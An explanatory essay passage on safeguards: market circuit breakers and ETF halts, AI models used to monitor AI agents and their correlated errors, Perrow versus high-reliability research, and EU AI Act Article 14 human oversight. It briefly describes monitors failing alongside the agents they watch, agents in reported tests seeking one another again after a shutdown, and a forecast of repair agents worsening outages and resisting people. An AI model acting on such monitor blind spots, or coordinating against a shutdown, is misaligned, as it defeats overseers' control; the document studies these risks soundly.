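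The halts made it harder for those prices to recover. Suppose a fund holds shares worth $100 but its price has fallen to $70, and each reopening can raise the price by at most 10%. Getting back to $100 takes four reopenings, or 20 minutes if a five-minute halt precedes each one. The SEC found that 60% of the day's halts came while prices were rising from their lows (Nadig, 2015, *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump*). Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports more than 1,000 halts in 327 exchange-traded products, and the exchange's narrow limits on reopening prices may have caused some of them.

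The halts did not start the trouble. Gerig and Murphy found that funds were more likely to halt if trading in them surged or available orders dropped sharply, as one would expect in any panic. A large fund of Nasdaq shares also fell much further than its holdings, although those shares had opened on time. But the halt rule, which was meant to give traders time to find the right price, kept them from reaching it in some funds.

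The market-wide circuit breaker had a different problem that morning. It relied on the S&P 500 index, which used Friday's closing price for any New York share that had not yet opened on its own exchange. The index therefore showed a fall of only 5.2%. At current prices, the shares in the largest S&P 500 fund had fallen 8%, past the 7% trigger. Because the index and the circuit breaker both followed their rules, the market stayed open.

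Regulators and exchanges later changed several of the rules. The Federal Register's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of the Fifteenth Amendment* (2017) describes an amendment under which a security stays halted until its main exchange reopens it. Some exchanges also began to extend a reopening auction and widen its price limits when buyers and sellers could not agree on a price within them. In March 2020, funds with these auction rules were less likely to halt again soon after reopening than funds without them, which is decent evidence that the change worked.

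Longer trading hours will test price limits again. Since 6 December 2026, people have been able to trade US shares for 23 hours a day from Sunday evening to Friday evening (Nam, 2026, *It's called '23/5'*). The New York Stock Exchange plans price limits of 20% for its overnight session (EconoTimes, 2026, *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits*). At an SEC meeting in September, participants warned that proposed limits could leave shares trading at unrealistic prices (Clancy, 2026, *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned*). For example, if overnight news cuts a share's value by 40%, a 20% limit will keep its price too high until the limit moves.

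### AI models that watch AI agents

A circuit breaker has to measure a number, but AI agents do much of their work in words. Developers therefore use other AI models as monitors, as in OpenAI's review system for risky actions. This greatly increases how much can be checked. If a model took one second to read each of the 70,000 messages and files in the OpenAI incident, 100 copies could read them all in about 12 minutes, which is soon enough to be useful.

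Coverage does not help if the monitor makes the same mistake as the agent. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues argue in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) that supervising models can inherit the biases of the agents they watch because they are built in much the same way. Their paper is conceptual, but others have measured the overlap.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims. When the models gave their verdicts in text, their errors had a correlation of 0.25, and both models were wrong on 13.3% of the false claims. If the two models in a pair are equally accurate and that correlation holds for false claims, each model alone is wrong on about 29% of them, and two independent models with that error rate would both be wrong on about 8%. Under these assumptions, a second monitor is well worth adding because it catches more than half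 of the false claims the first one misses, but it catches fewer than a designer who assumed independence would expect.

The study also tested probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activity instead of its answer. Probes reduced the shared mistakes to 9.1% because they were more accurate, but their errors were no more independent, with a correlation of 0.28. The models were judging fixed claims, and the overlap may be greater when one model checks another's work.

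Better models may not solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, even after allowing for accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the trend. Kim and colleagues found more overlap in mistakes between models with the same underlying architecture, so choosing monitors from different families should help somewhat. A crude numerical limit, such as a cap on the number of messages an agent can send, may help more. Such a cap has many faults, but it applies no matter how persuasive a message is.

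Some engineers want to go further and let agents repair failures. Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea, proposes that AI agents respond first when software breaks and call a person only if they are stuck. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this to work in many cases, but also expects a case in which the agents try to fix a problem that is beyond them and make it much worse. The people called in will then have to understand the original fault, what the agents have done to it, and what the agents are still doing, and Hochstein can even imagine them fighting the agents.

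This is a forecast, and Hochstein gives no example of it happening, but simpler automation has already done something similar. During the AWS outage, automatic health checks kept removing healthy machines from service until engineers turned the removal off. An agent can try many more things than a health check can, which usually makes it more useful but also makes it harder to follow when something goes badly wrong. A monitor that can only read and raise an alarm avoids most of this risk. If agents must act, their owner could limit them to two or three attempts and keep an off switch that does not depend on the agents to work.

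### Whether more safeguards make a system safer

Perrow would have predicted something like the events of August 2015. He argued that safeguards add parts and connections, so they create new ways for a system to surprise the people who run it. They can also hide faults, and they tempt managers to run the system faster or closer to its limits.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley thought Perrow was too pessimistic. From the 1980s they studied organisations that did hazardous work with very few serious accidents, including US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, which they called high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, several people watch each landing from different positions, and even a junior sailor can stop one. Authority normally follows rank, but in busy periods it moves to whoever knows most about the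 problem. The carriers seemed to combine central and local control, which Perrow had doubted a single organisation could do.

Perrow began with an accident and the Berkeley group with organisations that had avoided accidents, so both sides had chosen convenient cases. The political scientist Scott Sagan looked for a fairer test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses with US nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever gone off by accident or started a war, so the record seemed to favour the Berkeley group. Sagan reasoned that the near misses would be more informative, because if the Berkeley group was right, there should be few serious ones and the military should have learned from them.

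Safeguards can themselves create dangers. In the 1960s, to help prevent false alarms, the US Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland. If the base went silent, the crew could report whether it had been attacked. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, commanders could have lost contact with the base and the bomber at the same moment, as they would have in a Soviet attack, and mistaken the accident for one.

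Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. He also found that military organisations were often reluctant to report or learn from their mistakes, partly because the people involved would take the blame. La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had set out to describe how certain organisations work, and had never claimed that these could avoid accidents forever. That is fair, but it removes much of the reassurance others had taken from their work. Still, none of Sagan's near misses led to nuclear war, and in several somebody caught the mistake.

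The dispute is hard to settle in general because safeguards differ in what they add to a system. Profnath's price cap would have been one line in an existing program and depended on nothing else. The bomber at Thule brought fuel and nuclear weapons close to the radar it was protecting. The trading halts of August 2015 fall in between, because they were simple for a single company's shares but complicated for funds, whose prices depended on hundreds of other securities that could also stop trading. Before adding a safeguard, a designer can at least ask what information it relies on and what else will react when it acts.

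### The work that remains for people

People have to choose the limits. The US exchanges have moved the first market-wide trigger from 12% down to about 5%, up to 10% and back down to 7%, each time after experience revealed a problem. No formula would have given them 7% in 1988. People can set limits slowly, with records to consult and others to disagree with, which suits them much better than watching a screen for a rare event.

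Exchanges can also look for problems before anything goes wrong. In 2019 they prepared to rehearse the morning after a 20% fall, which has never happened under the current rules. They discovered that they had different plans for reopening, and that a shared data system rejected trade reports from a share's main exchange during a halt and counted closing prices as trade reports. Each rule was sensible by itself, but together they would have made the system discard the day's official closing prices after a real 20% fall. The exchanges fixed both problems by March 2020, when market-wide halts were triggered for the first time since 1997.

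Near misses offer the same chance if someone examines more than the part that broke. Knight failed to do this after its smaller loss in 2011.

The third decision that people should keep is whether to restart, at least where the cause could still be present. An exchange can reopen automatically after 15 minutes because a halt mainly gives traders time, and an auction finds a new price before normal trading resumes. In OpenAI's July 2026 tests, however, the agents still had the same reasons to look for one another when the tests resumed. A person who authorises such a restart should have to say what has changed since the shutdown and start with a small number of agents.

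## Laws that require a human overseer

Regulators in the United States and Europe require trading firms to put automatic limits on their programs. For AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place, the European Union relies more heavily on a person who watches the system and can overrule it. Article 14 of its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets out what that person must be able to do.

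### What Article 14 requires

Most of the Act's detailed duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are AI systems for listed uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement "has no effect" on the classification, so a company cannot avoid it just by adding a human reviewer, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

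The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text, requires the provider, usually the system's developer, to design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it in use. The supervisor must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
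- stop the system in a safe state.

The provider can build these oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

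Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act requires only that supervisors can "remain aware" of automation bias, so a provider might think a warning in the manual is enough. A warning would probably achieve little, since training and instructions did not prevent automation bias in experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning would not satisfy the law either, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

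They also find that the duty does not match the causes of the bias. Article 14 places the duty on the provider, but the deployer controls the supervisor's workload, training and working conditions. A cautious provider might also attach so many caveats to the output that supervisors overrule it too often, which would harm the deployer and the people it makes decisions about.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the law leaves a larger gap, because providers must specify oversight measures but deployers need not carry them out. That reading is open to dispute, since Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use. The article also mentions deployers' freedom to organise their own resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which seems to assume that they will implement them.

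### When the duty applies

As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) made the delay law in July 2026.

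| High-risk systems | When the duty applies |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and education | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by then | Only after a significant change to their design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without a change |
| AI in machinery | Through separate machinery rules, due by 2 August 2028 |

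The amendments did not reword Article 14 or Article 26, but they allow the Commission to limit several of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, for products covered by other EU laws that give at least equal protection, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A European standard on human oversight is still a draft. The German standards body, DIN, published it in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until October. Like Article 14, the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

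### Whether the duty covers failures between systems

Hiring software is a good test because the Act clearly covers it. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 employers used language models to rank the same applicants, and about a fifth of the applicants got no interviews. If each employer had a well-trained supervisor who could override the ranking, every system might still perform as its provider had promised, and no supervisor would see an anomaly in their own firm's records.

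The Act arguably still applies. Article 14 covers risks that arise when people use a system as intended, so it can apply even when nothing malfunctions. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think that even correct use may present a risk. Article 15 requires systems to be resilient to errors that arise from interaction with other systems, and Article 72 requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant. A provider that sold the same model to all 20 employers could hardly ignore such interactions.

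The argument is much weaker if the employers bought from different providers. Each provider would have to analyse an interaction with systems it cannot inspect, and each supervisor could stop only one of the systems. The Act requires a written agreement between a provider and the suppliers of its system's components, but the employers in this example supply nothing to one another. The rule for older systems leaves another gap. It depends on changes to a system's own design, so a system might remain exempt even if everything it interacts with changes.

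Gardhouse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI agents. They write that overseeing agents that interact requires information that "no single actor can obtain on its own", and suggest that the EU's AI Office or another central body pool what companies already report. They add that many agents may not count as high-risk. The booksellers' programs would not, because pricing books is not a listed use and multiplying by a fixed number is not AI under the Act's definition. *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines discuss interconnected systems, but the guidelines' purpose is to explain which systems are high-risk.

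### What trading law requires instead

The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted its market access rule in November 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that automatically block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price or size looks like a mistake. It was in force when Knight Capital's program ran out of control in 2012, but Knight's controls did not meet it, and the SEC fined the firm $12 million in its first case under the rule. Requiring automatic limits by law therefore does not guarantee that firms have them, but an inspector can test a limit by sending it a bad order, which is much easier than testing a person's attention.

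The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, are more detailed. A firm must limit the price, value and volume of its orders and the number of messages its programs send. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This is aimed at faults like the one on Knight's eighth server. The firm must also have a "kill" function that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

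People still have to monitor the trading, and their systems must alert them within five seconds of a problem. Knight lost an average of a little over $800,000 every five seconds. The automatic limits apply before an order leaves the firm, so the supervisor is a second safeguard.

Many firms can together cause a crash while each stays within its own limits, so EU law also requires trading venues to be able to halt or restrict trading when a price moves sharply. A venue receives every firm's orders and can respond to a sharp move without knowing who or what caused it.

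Lawmakers could not simply copy automatic trading halts for hiring. No exchange handles all job applications, no single number shows that something is wrong, and a pause harms applicants more than it harms most traders. They could still require automatic limits where a system's effects are easy to count, such as a cap on the number of payments an agent makes in an hour.

### Green's critique

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that they depend on abilities people do not show in practice. Officials are supposed to recognise when an algorithm's advice is wrong and overrule it, but studies find that they often follow bad advice and reject good advice.

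Green argues that such policies can do harm as well as fail. The promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm, and lets the agency and the vendor shift responsibility to front-line staff. He proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the decision, give evidence that the proposed oversight works, and let the public review its case.

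The AI Act avoids part of this problem because adding a human reviewer does not by itself change a system's classification. But Laux and Ruschemeier identify an exception that works much as Green feared. Some systems for listed uses are not classed as high-risk if they are not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". The provider decides whether its system qualifies, and the Act does not define a proper review, so an unproven human check can help exempt a system from the article that requires effective human oversight.

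Most of Green's evidence concerns officials who make one decision at a time, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. His conclusion probably applies even more strongly to interaction failures, though no study has tested this directly. A supervisor who struggles to spot a bad recommendation is unlikely to notice when several good ones combine to cause harm.

### The moral crumple zone

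A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that human supervisors often absorb blame similarly. When a complex system fails, the nearest person takes the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

Three Mile Island is one of Elish's cases. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the controls sent the signal to close the valve. The crew took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light did not show the valve's actual position. The presidential commission that investigated the accident criticised the training, the procedures and the design of the control room, but still called "inappropriate operator action" the major factor that made the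 accident serious.

A human supervisor can still be at fault. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at a phone. US accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also found that Uber had not done enough to prevent automation complacency. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

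This kind of blame is more likely when a failure arises between organisations, because each company can produce records showing that its system met its specification. The only thing left to criticise may then be that a supervisor did not step in. If the law requires a named supervisor, investigators have someone to question, but companies may also blame that person.

### The case for human oversight

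Supporters can accept most of this evidence and still defend human oversight, because catching errors is only one of its purposes. At a 2025 seminar described in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg listed accountability and human autonomy as other purposes. Lauber-Rönsberg also counted the review of a contested decision as human involvement.

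Someone who reviews complaints does not need to notice a rare event on a screen, because the complainant has already noticed it. This is especially useful for failures between organisations. An applicant whom 20 employers rejected may be the only person who knows about all 20 rejections. Similarly, a customer worked out the booksellers' price spiral. At the same seminar, Motahhare Eslami described studies in which ordinary users found harms that formal audits had missed.

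The power to stop a system is also valuable even if a machine notices the problem first. AWS's engineers needed that power during the outage to turn off the automatic health checks. A company that removed its supervisors because they missed warning signs would lose it.

These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they only partly support Article 14. Lauber-Rönsberg pointed out that the article covers a narrower set of activities, in which someone monitors a system in use and can intervene to reduce risk. Complaints need their own procedures and enough staff to answer them, as San Francisco officials found when they waited on hold to report stalled cars.

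Monitoring can also improve. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue that a supervisor is effective if they have enough control over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, and intentions that suit the role. Langer and colleagues say organisations can help by providing better displays, manageable workloads, clear duties and enough time, and recommend testing these arrangements and revising them repeatedly. Many of the supervisors who failed in earlier experiments and accidents lacked at least one of these things, so their failures do not prove that well-supported supervisors would also fail. However, the seminar produced a research framework and did not test how much these improvements would help.

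Sterz and colleagues also argue that anyone who meets their conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. If they are right, the same conditions can be used to identify a moral crumple zone, because a well-meaning supervisor who lacked the control or the facts was neither effective nor to blame. When a failure arises between two companies' systems, a supervisor at one company usually lacks both, unless the companies share information and agree on who can stop which system.

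### What evidence a regulator could demand

Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of Article 14 would give regulators a reason to ask for proof that oversight works. They warn that a single bad decision rarely proves automation bias, and expect courts to rely on experts who review logs, the information given to supervisors, and the time each decision took. An expert could conclude without an experiment, for example, that a supervisor who approved 200 ten-page files in an hour had not read them.

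Logs can show that oversight was poor, but they can't show that a supervisor would detect a particular failure. For that, a regulator could ask the organisation to:

1. describe the failure, its first visible sign and the time budget
2. show that the sign appears on the supervisor's normal screens, including any information it requires from other organisations
3. replay the failure without warning during ordinary shifts, with the usual workload, and record whether the supervisor notices, understands and stops it in time
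4. include harmless cases, to check that the supervisor is not simply stopping everything
5. show that the supervisor can stop the system without asking permission, and that stopping it is safe.

If a sign never appears on the supervisor's screens, the organisation fails without a replay. Otherwise, it needs enough replays to rule out luck. A supervisor who detects only 90% of failures has about a 35% chance of catching ten in a row. To show with 95% confidence that a supervisor detects at least 90%, the organisation would need 29 detections in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

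Frequent tests would make the supervisor more alert than usual, because people find more targets when targets are common. Even weekly tests would be far more frequent than most real interaction failures, and 29 of them would take almost seven months. Testing several supervisors at once would be faster, but the result would describe the group, not the supervisor named on the form.

The organisation and the regulator must also agree before the test on what counts as a failure. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below a provider's fairness limit of 80%, but the difference is one person, and a supervisor might reasonably consider the selection fair. Without an agreed definition, nobody can say whether a supervisor who let such a case pass in the test had missed a failure.

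When a failure arises between two companies' systems, both companies would have to take part in the replay. If they refuse, or if the supervisor cannot detect the failure within the time budget, the regulator could require an automatic limit or keep the two systems from acting on each other.
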